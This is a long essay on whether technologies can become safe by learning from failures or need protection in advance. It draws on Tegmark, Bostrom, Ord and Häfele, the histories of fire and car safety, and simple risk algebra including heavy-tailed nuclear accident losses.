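# Learning from mistakes versus preventing them in advance, as technologies grow more powerful

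## The argument and where it comes from

Most technologies became safer by trial and error, as people used them, suffered their failures and fixed what had gone wrong. Several physicists and philosophers argue that this stops working once a technology can do enough damage, because the first serious failure may do more harm than its lesson can make up for, or leave nobody to apply the lesson. They conclude that protections have to be in place before that failure happens. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky and others argue instead that safety itself comes from trial and error, and that people who try to block harms they have never seen give up a great deal and often block the wrong ones.

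The physicist Max Tegmark made the argument briefly in *The Wisdom Race Is Heating Up* (2016). He wrote the essay for Edge, a website that asks scientists and writers one question a year, and the Future of Life Institute, a think tank he helped to found, republished it in January 2016. He describes a race between the growing power of technology and the growing wisdom with which people manage it. In his account, power compounds because each breakthrough helps to produce the next, while wisdom has mostly come from mistakes. People saw the need for fire alarms and extinguishers after inventing fire, and for driving schools, seat belts and airbags after inventing the car. They could let their wisdom lag for a while because they would catch up when needed. For nuclear weapons, synthetic biology (the design of organisms by writing their DNA) and strong artificial intelligence, Tegmark wants people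 to have the wisdom in advance and get things right the first time, "because that might be the only time we'll have".

He put it more strongly in NHPR's *How To Make AI The Best Thing To Happen To Us*, an article for public radio. He called learning from mistakes "an awful strategy" for nuclear weapons or superintelligent AI, and said even a single mistake is unacceptable. His model for preventing mistakes is the Apollo programme, whose leaders thought through everything that could go wrong before they sent astronauts to the Moon. Apollo is an awkward model, though, because NASA learned from a disaster as well as planning ahead. In January 1967 a fire killed three astronauts in their capsule during a rehearsal on the launch pad, and NASA redesigned the capsule before it flew a crew.

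Tegmark asks for a move from reactive safety regulation to proactive risk prevention. Reactive safety regulation means writing or tightening rules after a failure has shown what goes wrong, as when a council puts lights at a crossing after a lorry has hit a cyclist there. Proactive risk prevention means acting against a harm before it has happened for the first time. A stair gate fitted before a baby can crawl is only a partial example, because a fall would be new to the family but the gate's makers know about falls from other children's accidents. Nearly all everyday prevention relies on what people have learned from someone else's accident. Tegmark's proposal is harder because it concerns harms that have not yet happened to anyone, so there are no earlier cases to learn from.

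### Bostrom's line between endurable and terminal harms

The reasoning predates the idea of a wisdom race. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) sorted risks by scope (how many people they affect), intensity (how badly they affect each person) and probability. He divided intensity into endurable and terminal. People recover from an endurable harm or find ways to cope with it, while a terminal harm kills them or permanently prevents them from living the sort of life they aspire to. For one person, a broken leg is endurable, but death, severe brain injury and a lifetime in prison are terminal. The distinction also applies to larger groups, for which a recession is endurable and a genocide that annihilates a people is terminal.

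An existential risk threatens human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. A familiar example is an asteroid as large as the one that many scientists think killed the dinosaurs. Bostrom excludes both world wars, the Black Death and the Chernobyl reactor accident because he considers them endurable for humankind as a whole, though he says that endurable does not mean acceptable. He argues that humanity has faced such disasters many times and has shaped its habits and institutions through trial and error in managing them.

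He calls that approach, "see what happens, limit damages, and learn from experience", unworkable for existential risks, because nobody would get the chance to learn. Societies would need the foresight to anticipate new kinds of threat and the will to act on it and bear the moral and economic costs. He doubts that inherited institutions or fears will help much, because both developed in response to survivable dangers. Markets won't supply enough protection either, because everyone benefits from a lower risk of extinction, whether or not they pay for it.

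Taken strictly, the claim is nearly true by definition, since nobody can recover from an unrecoverable harm and do better next time. People disagree about which technologies can cause such harm, and whether people could learn the same lesson from anything short of the full disaster.

### An earlier version, with a lower bar

Almost thirty years earlier, the German physicist Wolf Häfele had made a similar case about reactors in *Hypotheticality and the New Challenges* (1973). Goumri (2022) places the essay in a decade when promoters of nuclear energy had stopped calling accidents impossible and begun to call them hypothetical. Häfele, who had led nuclear programmes in West Germany, was one of those promoters. He writes that engineers normally build a machine, watch it fail and build a better one, much as a scientist moves between hypothesis and experiment. With reactor safety they must not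 work this way, he argues, because the consequences would reach too far: "Every country is too small for that".

Häfele and Bostrom make different claims. Häfele argues that the accidents would do too much harm to be an acceptable way to learn, while Bostrom argues that no one would be left to learn from them. A country can survive a reactor accident, and Bostrom's list of disasters that people learned from includes the worst one up to that time. Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini, who studied organisations that run hazardous technologies with almost no serious failures, later took Häfele's approach and compared the harm an error does with the value of its lesson. Discussions of technologies that people must get right the first time often confuse the two claims, which need different evidence.

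The philosopher Toby Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, follows Bostrom closely. He writes that existential risks require "foresight rather than trial and error" because they allow no second chances. He dates the change to the first atomic explosion, when humanity became powerful enough that it might destroy itself. He also borrows the astronomer Carl Sagan's idea that people have become powerful without becoming "commensurately wise", which is the same idea as Tegmark's race.

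### The five premises

The argument needs five premises:

1. People learn from a failure only if some of them survive it, are able to change what they do, and can bear the price of the lesson.
2. The worst failure that a technology can cause grows with its power.
3. For some technologies, that worst failure passes the point where the lesson is affordable.
4. Near misses, small accidents and tests will not teach enough beforehand.
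5. Foresight can do better, at a tolerable cost.

Therefore, for these technologies, protection must come before the first serious failure.

Hardly anyone denies that learning from a disaster requires survivors. In Axios' *What existential risk can teach us about the coronavirus pandemic* (2020), Ord adds that trial and error only works while people still feel the sting of the last error, within a couple of election cycles or sometimes a few generations. Experts had predicted a pandemic like COVID-19, but governments had let their defences lapse. If Ord is right, societies learn badly even from disasters they can survive when those disasters come once a century.

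Premise 2 is about the worst case, but people easily mistake it for a claim about the usual case, which has improved enormously. Ord reports that life expectancy, which had hovered between 20 and 30 years since the beginning of agriculture, is now 72. He quotes the historian Thomas Macaulay, who asked in 1830 on what principle people who see nothing but improvement behind them should expect deterioration ahead, and he grants that the burden of proof lies with the pessimist. Over the same period, the worst case got worse. By Ord's account, the one bomb dropped on Hiroshima did the damage of thousands of earlier bombs. A long record of improvement is weaker evidence about the worst case than it seems. Bostrom points out that people can only look back on a history their ancestors survived, so past survival is poor evidence that survival comes easily. An opponent can answer that more power also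 brings more protection. Ord agrees, and thinks that without technology natural disasters would eventually wipe out humanity.

The strength of premise 3 depends on what "can" means. Bostrom uses a subjective notion of risk, in which a danger exists if people cannot rule it out on their best current knowledge, even if it later proves impossible. His example is the worry among the builders of the first atomic bomb that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. This reading makes the premise easy to satisfy, perhaps too easy, since a sufficiently ignorant person can rule out very little. Bostrom recognizes this difficulty. He accepts the subjective notion as the core of the Precautionary Principle, the rule that lack of proof is no excuse for ignoring a danger, but warns that stronger versions easily become simplistic.

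Estimates of existential risk do not settle the question either, because they are only judgements, though both Bostrom and Ord have thought about the subject for a long time. Bostrom thought it misguided to put the chance of an existential disaster below 25 per cent. Ord puts the risk at about one in a hundred for the twentieth century and one in six for the twenty-first, and says that such figures cannot be precise because unprecedented events have no long-run frequency.

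The argument depends on premise 4 even if the worst case is extinction, because without it people could learn all they need from smaller failures. Häfele gives the most careful reason for believing it. Engineers cannot make reactors safe by letting them melt down repeatedly and learning from each accident, so they divide the problem and test the pressure vessel, the control rods and the pumps separately. To predict how the whole plant will behave, they must then assume how the parts interact, and they may be wrong. They can test larger and larger units instead, but the results depend more and more on the particular conditions of the day, and a test of the whole plant proves only that one device worked at one time and place. They can add safeguards to make the calculated chance of failure as low as they like, but never zero. Häfele places the remaining risk in the domain of "hypotheticality",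 in which experiment cannot settle an argument.

Sagan and the atmospheric chemist Richard Turco make the same point more drily in a 1990 book, quoted by Today in Science History. They write that nuclear winter, the cooling that would follow if smoke from burning cities blocked the sun, cannot be fully verified by experiment, "at least not more than once". Smaller events do provide evidence about some risks. Bostrom notes that small meteors strike the Earth often enough to help scientists estimate the chance of a large one, but he thinks most of the serious existential risks have no such precedent. Much depends on this premise in the debate over AI, since one side expects developers to learn what they need from the failures of weaker systems and the other does not.

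### What opponents deny

Opponents most often attack premise 5. *Can Big Government Fend Off Human Extinction* (Washington Legal Foundation, 2020), a review of Ord's book, criticizes him for repeatedly claiming "knowledge he cannot have". It praises his chapter on natural risks as rigorous because most such events have happened before. Ord and the reviewer thus agree on where the evidence ends, but Ord concludes that people must rely on foresight beyond that point, while the reviewer concludes that nobody has such foresight.

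Critics can point to the advocates' own record of ranking risks. In 2002, Bostrom ranked the ways humanity might come to a sudden end, putting the deliberate misuse of self-copying nanomachines first and nuclear war second, with badly programmed superintelligence and engineered pathogens further down. In 2020, Ord singled out biotechnology and AI as the emerging technologies that especially concerned him. Bostrom offered his ranking only as a basis for discussion, and forecasters should revise their rankings as evidence comes in. Still, a government that had followed the 2002 ranking would have spent first on guarding against machines that nobody has yet built. Bostrom also includes "something unforeseen" in every class of disaster, which is honest but does not support premise 5.

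Accurate predictions can also fail to prevent harm. Bostrom observes that people predicted the nuclear arms race and it happened anyway. Tegmark's explanation is that governments and firms get stuck in a bad Nash equilibrium, in which each party does the best it can for itself given what the others do, but all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Where this is the problem, better prediction will not solve it, and prevention requires agreements that the parties have so far had reason to avoid.

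Someone can therefore accept premise 3, believing that a technology could end human history, and still reject the conclusion. They might reject premise 4 because they think people can learn enough from near misses. Or they might agree that people can't learn enough beforehand, but deny that planners can do any better.

Another objection is that the measures taken to prevent a disaster may be as dangerous as the technology. Bostrom wants states to regulate advanced nanotechnology before anyone releases a destructive replicator. In the extreme case, he defends a pre-emptive attack on a country that refuses, because waiting for a demonstration of the danger "might itself be the end". But a power strong enough to stop every dangerous project on Earth might become a repressive world government too stable to overthrow, which Bostrom also lists as an existential disaster.

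The same worry came up over Bostrom's later "vulnerable world hypothesis". *Nick Bostrom an introduction draft* summarizes it as the claim that innovation, driven largely by trial and error, generates increasingly catastrophic risks. A commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay against the hypothesis, defended Bostrom as fully aware that surveillance and totalitarian rule carry astronomical risks of their own. The essay's author conceded that Bostrom offers the hypothesis as one reason for such measures, to be weighed against others, but still rejected that narrower claim.

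People can accept this conclusion and still support using a technology. Häfele believed that nobody could learn ultimate reactor safety by trial and error and that some risk would always remain. He wanted to compare that risk with the risks of the alternatives, including solar power on a global scale, and he thought it fully legitimate to build reactors in very large numbers if nuclear power compared favorably.

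## How fire and cars became safer through failures

Fire and cars are Tegmark's examples of learning from mistakes, and both became far safer. They are the fairest test of premise 1, that people learn only from failures they can survive, act on and bear.

Reactive safety regulation usually follows the same steps. A failure hurts people, and investigators identify a cause. A legislature or agency writes a rule to address that cause, inspectors enforce it, and after some years the harm measurably falls. The process can stall at any step. Investigators sometimes blame the wrong thing, and officials often leave a good rule unenforced.

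### Fire

The Great Fire of London began in a bakery in September 1666 and burned for four days. It destroyed most of the old walled city, including about 13,200 houses. Londoners recorded only a handful of deaths, but may have missed others among the poor. The authorities hanged Robert Hubert, a French watchmaker who confessed to starting the fire, although he had not reached London until two days after it began. Anyone could see that the fire had spread because the houses were timber and stood close together, so preventing the next one hardly depended on knowing who had started this one.

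Earlier kings had ordered Londoners to build in brick, but Londoners mostly ignored them. Parliament's 1667 rebuilding law had a better chance because the timber houses were gone and surveyors would check the new ones. It required outer walls of brick or stone and set heights and wall thicknesses for four classes of house. Fires still broke out, and in 1676 one destroyed hundreds of houses in Southwark, across the river. But the City itself did not burn on anything like the scale of 1666 until German bombers attacked it in 1940. London could learn from the fire and rebuild because Parliament, the brickmakers and the rest of England had survived it. A tax on coal helped pay for the rebuilding.

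In March 1911 a fire broke out at the Triangle Shirtwaist Company, a blouse factory on the top three floors of a ten-storey building in New York. It killed 146 workers, most of them young immigrant women. A stairway door on the ninth floor was locked, the outside fire escape collapsed under the people on it, and the fire brigade's ladders were too short. New York State set up a commission that inspected factories across the state, and within a few years the legislature had passed dozens of laws on its advice. Owners now had to keep exit doors unlocked during working hours, hold fire drills, limit the number of workers on a floor and put sprinklers in many tall factories. Enforcement was weaker. A jury acquitted the Triangle's two owners of manslaughter, and in 1913 a court fined one of them 20 dollars for locking a door at another factory.

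In November 1942, a fire at the Cocoanut Grove, a Boston nightclub, killed 492 people. The club was filled to about twice its legal capacity. The main entrance was a revolving door, which jammed when the crowd pushed against it. Other doors were locked or opened inwards, and cloth decorations helped the fire spread. A fire inspector had approved the club about a week earlier. Boston and other cities then required outward-opening doors beside every revolving door, along with emergency lighting and clear exit signs, and restricted flammable decorations.

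Officials could have known most of this already. In 1903 about 600 people died at the Iroquois Theatre in Chicago, where many of the audience could not find or open the exits. Within forty years, fires in a theatre, a factory and a nightclub with blocked exits killed more than 1,200 people. After each fire, lawmakers concentrated on the kind of building that had just burned. Even for nightclubs, the lesson was partly forgotten. In 2003 a band's fireworks lit the foam on the walls of the Station nightclub in Rhode Island, which had no sprinklers. The crowd jammed the main door, and 100 people died.

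Fire deaths in the United States fell from about 7,400 in 1977 to about 3,700 in 2023, according to the National Fire Protection Association, an American standards body. The population grew by roughly half over the same period, so the risk to each person fell by about two thirds. Lessons from the famous disasters explain only part of this decline. Most people who die in fires die at home, one or two at a time, and smoke alarms and a decline in smoking probably saved more lives than any rule about exits. The exit rules had the narrower aim of preventing fires that kill hundreds in one building, and no accidental building fire in the United States has killed as many people since the Cocoanut Grove fire in 1942.

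### Cars

The data on car safety are much better, because governments have counted both the deaths and the miles. In 1921 about 24 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles that vehicles travelled. The rate was about 15 in 1930, 7 in 1950 and 5.5 in 1966. The *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026), from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), puts it at 1.10 in 2025, down from 1.19 in 2024. The 2025 rate is less than a twentieth of the 1921 rate. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) projects a rate of 0.99 for the first three months of 2026, though winter rates are usually lower than full-year rates.

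The most useful device in this history is the three-point seat belt, which Volvo introduced in its cars in 1959. Its engineer Nils Bohlin had designed the belt to hold both the chest and the hips, and Volvo let other manufacturers use the patent. Most American cars went without it for another fifteen years. Many carmakers and officials still blamed crashes on bad drivers, so they tried to prevent them through driver training and traffic policing.

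The lawyer Ralph Nader attacked this view in *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965). He accused carmakers of selling dangerous designs, above all the Chevrolet Corvair. He also criticized the government for standards so lax that a driver had to be perfect to avoid an accident, according to ABC17 News. General Motors hired detectives to investigate his private life, and its president had to apologize before a Senate committee. In 1966 Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, which let the federal government set safety standards for new cars. The first took effect in January 1968. A government investigation later concluded that the early Corvair handled no worse than comparable cars of its time. Nader may have been wrong about the Corvair, but his broader claim, that cars injured people in crashes they could have survived, held up well.

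The standards required seat belts in new cars but did not require people to wear them. For the 1974 models, regulators tried a device that stopped the engine from starting until the people in front had buckled up, but drivers hated it so much that Congress abolished it within the year. *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS* (Simons, Blincoe and Kahane, 2024), a study of the federal standards, reports that belt use was still below 15 per cent in 1983. New York passed the first American law requiring people to wear belts in 1984, fourteen years after the Australian state of Victoria. Most other states followed, and by 2007 more than 80 per cent of people in cars wore belts.

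In 2009 IIHS, a research institute funded by insurers, crashed a 1959 Chevrolet Bel Air into a 2009 Chevrolet Malibu to show how much cars themselves had changed. The Bel Air's passenger compartment collapsed, while the Malibu's held. Readings from the crash dummies suggested that the Bel Air's driver would have died and the Malibu's driver would probably have walked away.

### How many lives the technology saved

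The fullest estimate comes from *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* (Kahane, 2015), a study for NHTSA. It concludes that these technologies saved an estimated 613,501 lives between 1960 and 2012, more than half of them through seat belts. Kahane started with the number of people who died and estimated how many more would have died without the technologies.

Kahane estimated how many lives safety technologies had saved by working backwards from every recorded death in a car or light truck from 1975 onwards, and extended the method back to 1960. The calculation removes the effect of each technology in turn, starting with the newest. Suppose 100 belted drivers died in head-on crashes with other vehicles in cars that had air bags. Earlier NHTSA studies, which compared cars built just before and just after each improvement, found that air bags cut such deaths by 25.3 per cent. Without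 air bags, 100 ÷ (1 − 0.253), or about 134, would have died. Belts cut the risk by 42 per cent, so without belts either, 134 ÷ (1 − 0.42), or 231, would have died. Steering columns that give way when a driver hits them cut it by a further 12.1 per cent, so with the old rigid columns 263 would have died. The 100 deaths therefore imply 163 lives saved: 34 by air bags, 97 by belts and 32 by steering columns.

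Simons and colleagues extended the work to 2019 and estimated that safety improvements had saved more than 860,000 lives since 1968. *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives*, an NHTSA press release, credits the federal standards with all of them. The study attributes 552,174, or 64 per cent, to the standards and the rest to manufacturers' voluntary improvements. Even with that correction, the standards seem well worth their cost. All the safety technology, voluntary and required, cost about $1 trillion over 52 years and saved $3.7 trillion in medical bills, lost work, damage and similar losses, not counting any value placed on life itself.

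### Two reasons for doubt

The death rate fell by about three quarters between 1921 and 1966, before the federal government set any standards for cars. It fell by about 3 per cent a year, and slightly more slowly afterwards. Traffic lights, driving tests, better roads and better hospitals also came from experience, so the early decline is still evidence for trial and error. It is weaker evidence that people become safer because scandals lead to federal laws.

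Kahane's figures help separate the causes. They cover only deaths of people inside cars and light trucks, so they are lower than the rates for all road deaths.

| Year | Occupant deaths per 100 million miles | Kahane's estimate without the safety technology |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 4.26 | 4.28 |
| 1966 | 4.57 | 4.61 |
| 1977 | 2.44 | 2.70 |
| 1983 | 1.92 | 2.19 |
| 2007 | 1.08 | 2.20 |
| 2012 | 0.82 | 1.86 |

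The rate nearly halved in the eleven years after the 1966 law, but Kahane estimates that it would have fallen by about 41 per cent even without the new technology in cars. He points to the new interstate highways, the move to cities, the growing share of women drivers, the lower speed limit and the ageing of the baby boomers, who had pushed the rate up when they began to drive in large numbers in the early 1960s. Between 1983 and 2007 the rate fell to 1.08, but he estimates that it would have stayed at about 2.2 without the technology. From 1960 to 2012 the rate fell by 81 per cent, with safer vehicles and all other factors contributing almost equally.

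The economist Sam Peltzman argued in *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975) that drivers had responded to the federal standards by taking more risks, since they had less reason to avoid a crash that would harm them less. Similarly, a driver with good tyres may take a wet bend faster than one with worn tyres, and so use up some of the extra safety. Peltzman looked at seat belts, padded dashboards, stronger windscreens, double braking systems and the new steering columns. According to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*, he found that total deaths had not fallen. In his account, fewer people died inside cars but more died outside them. Robertson (1977) challenged this in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*.

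If Peltzman was right, a society could go through every step of reactive regulation and gain nothing. Most later work on ordinary drivers has found a smaller effect than he did. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some riskier driving, but the engineering gains appeared to far outweigh it. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) reran Peltzman's basic model on richer data and found little or no offsetting. In *Seat Belt Usage and Compensating Behavior*, the security writer Bruce Schneier quotes the abstract of a study that used belt-use figures from every American state. The study found that belts reduced total deaths, though by much less than NHTSA had assumed, and no significant support for the idea that belted drivers endanger others.

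The best case for Peltzman comes from motor racing. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* finds that Formula One drivers became more reckless as their cars became safer, so the safety changes of 1963 to 1973 left the number of casualties about the same. But racing drivers are paid to use any added safety to go faster, so the result may not apply to commuters, who mostly want to get to work.

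In an interview, Chicago Booth's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, Peltzman has since called his original study "a primitive piece of work" and says he never opposed wearing belts. He recalls asking a research assistant to estimate how many people would have died without the standards, and the assistant could find no benefit. The study's early date may partly explain that result. By Kahane's figures, safety technology prevented only about 5 per cent of occupant deaths in 1972, because most cars on the road were still old. An effect of that size is hard to see in a national death total that fell by a fifth between 1973 and 1974 alone, during the oil crisis.

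Peltzman's theory does point to a weakness in Kahane's method, though, which takes the number of crashes as given. If belts led some people to drive faster and crash more often, the calculation would include lives that belts saved in those extra crashes. The underlying rate stayed flat between 1983 and 2007, when campaigns against drunk driving and better emergency care should have lowered it, so there is room for such an effect. Kahane suggests that more elderly drivers, smaller cars, top-heavy sport utility vehicles and people in a greater hurry may have cancelled out those gains. Some of that hurry could be the effect Peltzman described. The total of 613,501 is therefore probably somewhat high, but the evidence does not support cutting it to near zero.

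Progress has also slowed. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* gives a rate for all road deaths of 1.08 per 100 million vehicle miles in 2014, so the 2025 rate of 1.10 is only a return to about the same level. The death rate can fail to fall even as cars get safer. Simons and colleagues estimate that vehicle safety technology saved about 30,000 lives a year at the start of that period and 40,000 by the middle of it.

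### What the lessons cost

More than 2.3 million people died in motor vehicle crashes in the United States between 1960 and 2012, according to Kahane. Not all of these deaths were necessary for learning how to make driving safer. Many people died in ways that nobody yet knows how to prevent by means people would accept, and many others died long after somebody had found the remedy.

The deaths from the delay over seat belts are the easiest to estimate. Kahane estimates that belts saved 1,151 lives in 1984 and 5,971 in 1988, after states began to require people to wear them. Most of those belts had been in the cars for years, so once most cars had them, a few thousand more people probably died each year without a law. New York's law came twenty-five years after Volvo's belt, and for most of that time people lacked the will to act. Engineers already understood the danger and had built the remedy,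 so better foresight would have done little to shorten the delay. Tegmark's proposal to work out in advance what could go wrong addresses ignorance, which accounts for only some of these deaths.

A rule that applies only to new products works slowly, even if everyone obeys it. By 1975, seven years after the first standards, Kahane's index of the risk from the vehicle itself had fallen by less than 10 per cent from its 1960 level. By 2012, every new car and light truck had electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid, but only about a fifth of all cars and light trucks on the road had it.

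### Why the learning worked

The United States could absorb these losses because car crashes kill a few people at a time. In a bad year more than 50,000 people died, but no single crash threatened the institutions that had to respond. The London fire of 1666 came much closer to being too large to recover from, since it destroyed most of the city, but the people and money needed to rebuild were outside the burned area. Each failure must be small relative to the society that has to learn from it, even if the total loss is enormous.

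Car crashes are also numerous and alike. NHTSA has detailed records of more than 1.6 million deaths since 1975, enough for its statisticians to tell which safety rules work. They found that a third brake light, mounted high on the back of the car, prevents about 4.3 per cent of rear-end collisions, an effect too small for individual drivers to notice. They found no significant effect from daytime running lights or rear-window defoggers. Fire investigators had far fewer disasters to compare, so they had to rely more on what they could learn from a single ruined building. Airlines also have few crashes, and partly make up for this by studying near misses.

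The causes were also easy to see. A locked door or a steering column in a driver's chest leaves little doubt about what went wrong, and the injury follows within seconds or minutes. The harm from smoking, by contrast, can take decades to appear. Kahane compares the fall in vehicle risk with death rates among Americans in their sixties. Cancer deaths in that group were slightly higher in 1990 than in 1960, which he suggests may reflect people who took up smoking in the 1940s and 1950s. By the time those deaths appeared in the statistics, another generation had been smoking for years. The harm from some drugs is similarly delayed, which is one argument for testing them before sale.

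Finally, regulators had time to fix safety measures that caused harm themselves. Early air bags opened with enough force to kill some children and small adults, though they saved many more people. Carmakers later added switches to turn off the passenger bag in some vehicles, made the bags less forceful, and then developed systems that keep the bag from inflating, or inflate it gently, when a child is in the seat. Each improvement took years to reach most cars, but in the meantime a badly designed air bag could hurt only the people in its own car.

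## When a mistake costs more than its lesson is worth

A badly designed air bag could hurt only the people in one car, so carmakers could tolerate the mistake and learn from it. But Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini, who had studied air traffic controllers, electricity grid operators and aircraft carrier crews, wrote in *Working in Practice but Not in Theory* (1991) that in some operations a major failure does more harm than its lessons are worth. The organisations that run these operations therefore cannot improve by letting major failures happen.

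For most technologies, this test is more useful than Bostrom's because applying it doesn't require predicting human extinction. But the test depends on what a lesson is worth, and simple algebra gives a surprising answer. The algebra here is an unpublished illustration, and most of its numbers are invented.

### Why size alone does not settle the matter

Suppose a failure does an amount of harm C. Investigators find the cause, and their fix lowers the chance of failure by d each time someone uses the technology. If people use it N more times, the fix prevents N × d failures on average, and therefore N × d × C of harm. The lesson is worth more than the mistake when N × d × C is greater than C. Since C cancels, this is true whenever N × d is greater than 1, meaning that the fix prevents more than one later failure of the same kind on average.

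Suppose an airliner crash costs $300 million and leads to a fix that lowers the chance of a crash by one in ten million per flight. Over the next 30 million flights, the fix prevents three crashes and saves $900 million, which is three times what the first crash cost. The ratio would be the same if each crash cost $300 billion, because the fix would then save $900 billion.

But if a rocket will fly only ten more times, cutting the chance of an explosion from 5 per cent to zero prevents only half an explosion on average. The lesson from one explosion is then worth half of what it cost, however valuable the rocket's cargo.

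A fix can't prevent more failures than would have happened without it. If people can expect less than one further failure over a technology's remaining life, what they learn from a failure can't make up for the harm it did. La Porte and Consolini's description therefore fits technologies that people rarely use, or that rarely fail, better than it fits dangerous technologies in general.

The size of a failure does matter when the assumptions don't hold. A very large failure can reduce N, because people may give up the technology. After the airship *Hindenburg* burned in 1937 and killed 36 people, passenger airships soon went out of use, so there were few later flights that the lessons could make safer. Doubling a loss can also more than double the harm. A family that loses a tenth of its income for ten years can usually adapt, but one that loses a whole year's income at once may lose its home.

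The algebra also leaves out cheaper ways to learn. If engineers can find the same fault in a laboratory for $1 million, they have no reason to wait for a crash, no matter how many later crashes the lesson would prevent.

### The cost threshold

The size of the harm matters directly when people can buy prevention at a fixed price. Suppose a measure costs K and averts m failures, each of which would have cost C. The measure pays when m × C is greater than K. If it costs $1 billion and averts 20 failures, it pays when each failure would have cost more than $50 million. C does not cancel this time because prevention need not cost more when the harm is greater. For example, a sprinkler costs the same whether the warehouse holds bricks or paintings.

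The same calculation applies to car safety. Safety technology in American cars cost about $1 trillion and saved more than 860,000 lives, or about $1.2 million per life. It justified its cost if preventing a death was worth more than that, even without counting the injuries and damage it also prevented. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015) use $6 million per death in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, a statistical study of nuclear accidents, and describe that figure as the low end of the values American agencies adopt.

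The hardest number to estimate is m, the number of failures that would happen while people were learning, which may be far fewer than if they learned nothing. Suppose that without prevention, engineers would suffer two failures, then find the fault and fix it for $200 million. Spending $1 billion on prevention would avoid both failures and the cost of the fix, so it pays only if each failure would have cost more than $400 million, eight times the threshold if the engineers learned nothing.

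Nobody knows m before the first failure. If planners guard against a fault that would never have caused a failure, m is zero and they have wasted their money, however large they imagined C to be. Much of the case for trial and error rests on doubt that anyone can estimate m in advance.

### The ruin threshold

A failure that ends the series of trials reduces N to zero, so its lesson is worth nothing to the people it ruined. Suppose a share q of all failures end the series. The chance of surviving one failure is then 1 − q, and the chance of surviving k failures is (1 − q)^k.

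| Share of failures that end the series (q) | Chance of surviving 10 failures | 50 failures | 200 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 95% | 82% |
| 1% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 10% | 35% | 0.5% | practically none |

Fifty lessons is a small number compared with road safety, where there are records of more than a million deaths. If even one failure in a thousand killed everyone, nobody would live to collect that many records.

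The calculation assumes that failures are independent and that q stays the same, and both assumptions are doubtful. A society still recovering from one disaster may be less able to survive the next. But people may also learn to contain failures as well as prevent them, which would lower q. If q starts at 10 per cent and each lesson reduces it by a tenth of its current value, the chance of surviving 50 failures rises from 0.5 per cent to about 36 per cent.

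Growing power can instead raise q. If q starts at 0.1 per cent and rises by a tenth of its current value after each failure, the fiftieth failure is about a hundred times as likely as the first to end the series. The chance of surviving all fifty is then about 30 per cent, compared with 95 per cent if q stays constant. In these terms, Tegmark's race between power and wisdom determines whether q rises or falls. A good record offers little reassurance when a technology is changing quickly, because most of the danger in this example comes from the last ten or fifteen failures.

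Whether a mistake is ruinous also depends on who has to learn from it. A crash can bankrupt an airline, but its competitors can still read the accident report and fix their own aircraft. The fire of 1666 could have destroyed London for good, and other cities could still have learned to build in brick. A failure leaves nobody to learn from it only when everyone is exposed to it, which is the case that concerns Bostrom and Ord.

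### Harms that outrun the response

A series of small steps can lead to harm that outweighs anything people learn from it. Suppose that infections with a new disease double every three days, and health officials need 60 days to notice the outbreak, agree on a response and carry it out. Infections double twenty times in that period, so one case becomes more than a million. If the officials need only 30 days, one case becomes about a thousand. No single infection does harm on that scale, and the total damage depends on how many times infections double before anyone acts.

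Air bags and epidemics differ partly in how fast their harm grows. An air bag that injured a child did not cause other air bags to do the same, so the harm grew only with the number of cars on the road.

In *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) point out that lockdowns and border closures do the most good before a disease has spread widely, when officials know least about it. They think AI could pose a similar problem, because a flaw in one model can spread to the many products that companies build on it, and it may be too late to intervene by the time anyone understands the effects. Their argument is largely by analogy, and they expect less severe risks from AI systems with few connections to other systems.

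Acting early also means acting on false alarms. In 1976 the United States vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu epidemic that never came. Officials facing a fast-growing harm cannot avoid this problem by waiting for proof, but they can limit the harm from a false alarm by choosing measures that are easy to reverse.

### When past losses understate the worst one

To use either threshold, people need some idea of how bad the next failure could be. They usually get it from past failures, which works well for some harms and badly for others.

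Car crashes are in the first group. Even a terrible crash causes only a tiny share of a year's road deaths, so one more crash hardly changes the average. Statisticians call such harms thin-tailed, because the chance of an event falls very quickly as its severity increases. With a heavy-tailed harm, one event can do more damage than all the others combined.

The usual model of a heavy tail is a power law, in which the chance that a loss exceeds x is proportional to x^(−α). The smaller the exponent α, the heavier the tail. A loss at least ten times as large is a thousand times rarer when α is 3, but only about three and a half times rarer when α is 0.55. If α is 1 or less, large losses are so common relative to their size that the theoretical average is infinite. In practice, the average of past losses jumps with each new record loss and is a poor guide to future losses.

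Wheatley and his co-authors estimated an α of about 0.55 for nuclear power accidents after 1980. They collected 174 accidents from 1946 onwards and converted the damage, including deaths, into dollars. The Fukushima disaster of 2011 accounted for nearly 60 per cent of the total, so an average calculated in 2010 would have left out most of the damage.

Yet the nuclear industry had learned from its failures. After a fire at Windscale in England in 1957, engineers adopted the idea of putting several barriers between the fuel and the outside world. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, operators began to train on simulators that copied their own control rooms. Accidents costing more than $20 million became less frequent per reactor for decades, and their median cost fell from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterwards.

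At the same time, the tail of the loss distribution grew heavier. After 1980, the chance of a loss fell more slowly with its size than it had before. Wheatley and colleagues suggest that this may fit a known pattern, in which better controls in complex systems suppress small failures but sometimes allow more or larger extreme ones.

They also suggest that a change in reporting may explain part of the shift. After Three Mile Island, operators may have reported more small accidents, which would lower the median without making anything safer. The later estimate rests on only 59 accidents, and a few of them dominate the total, so the data do not prove that safety measures made the worst accidents worse. They do show that people can reduce both the number of accidents and their typical cost without gaining much protection against the largest.

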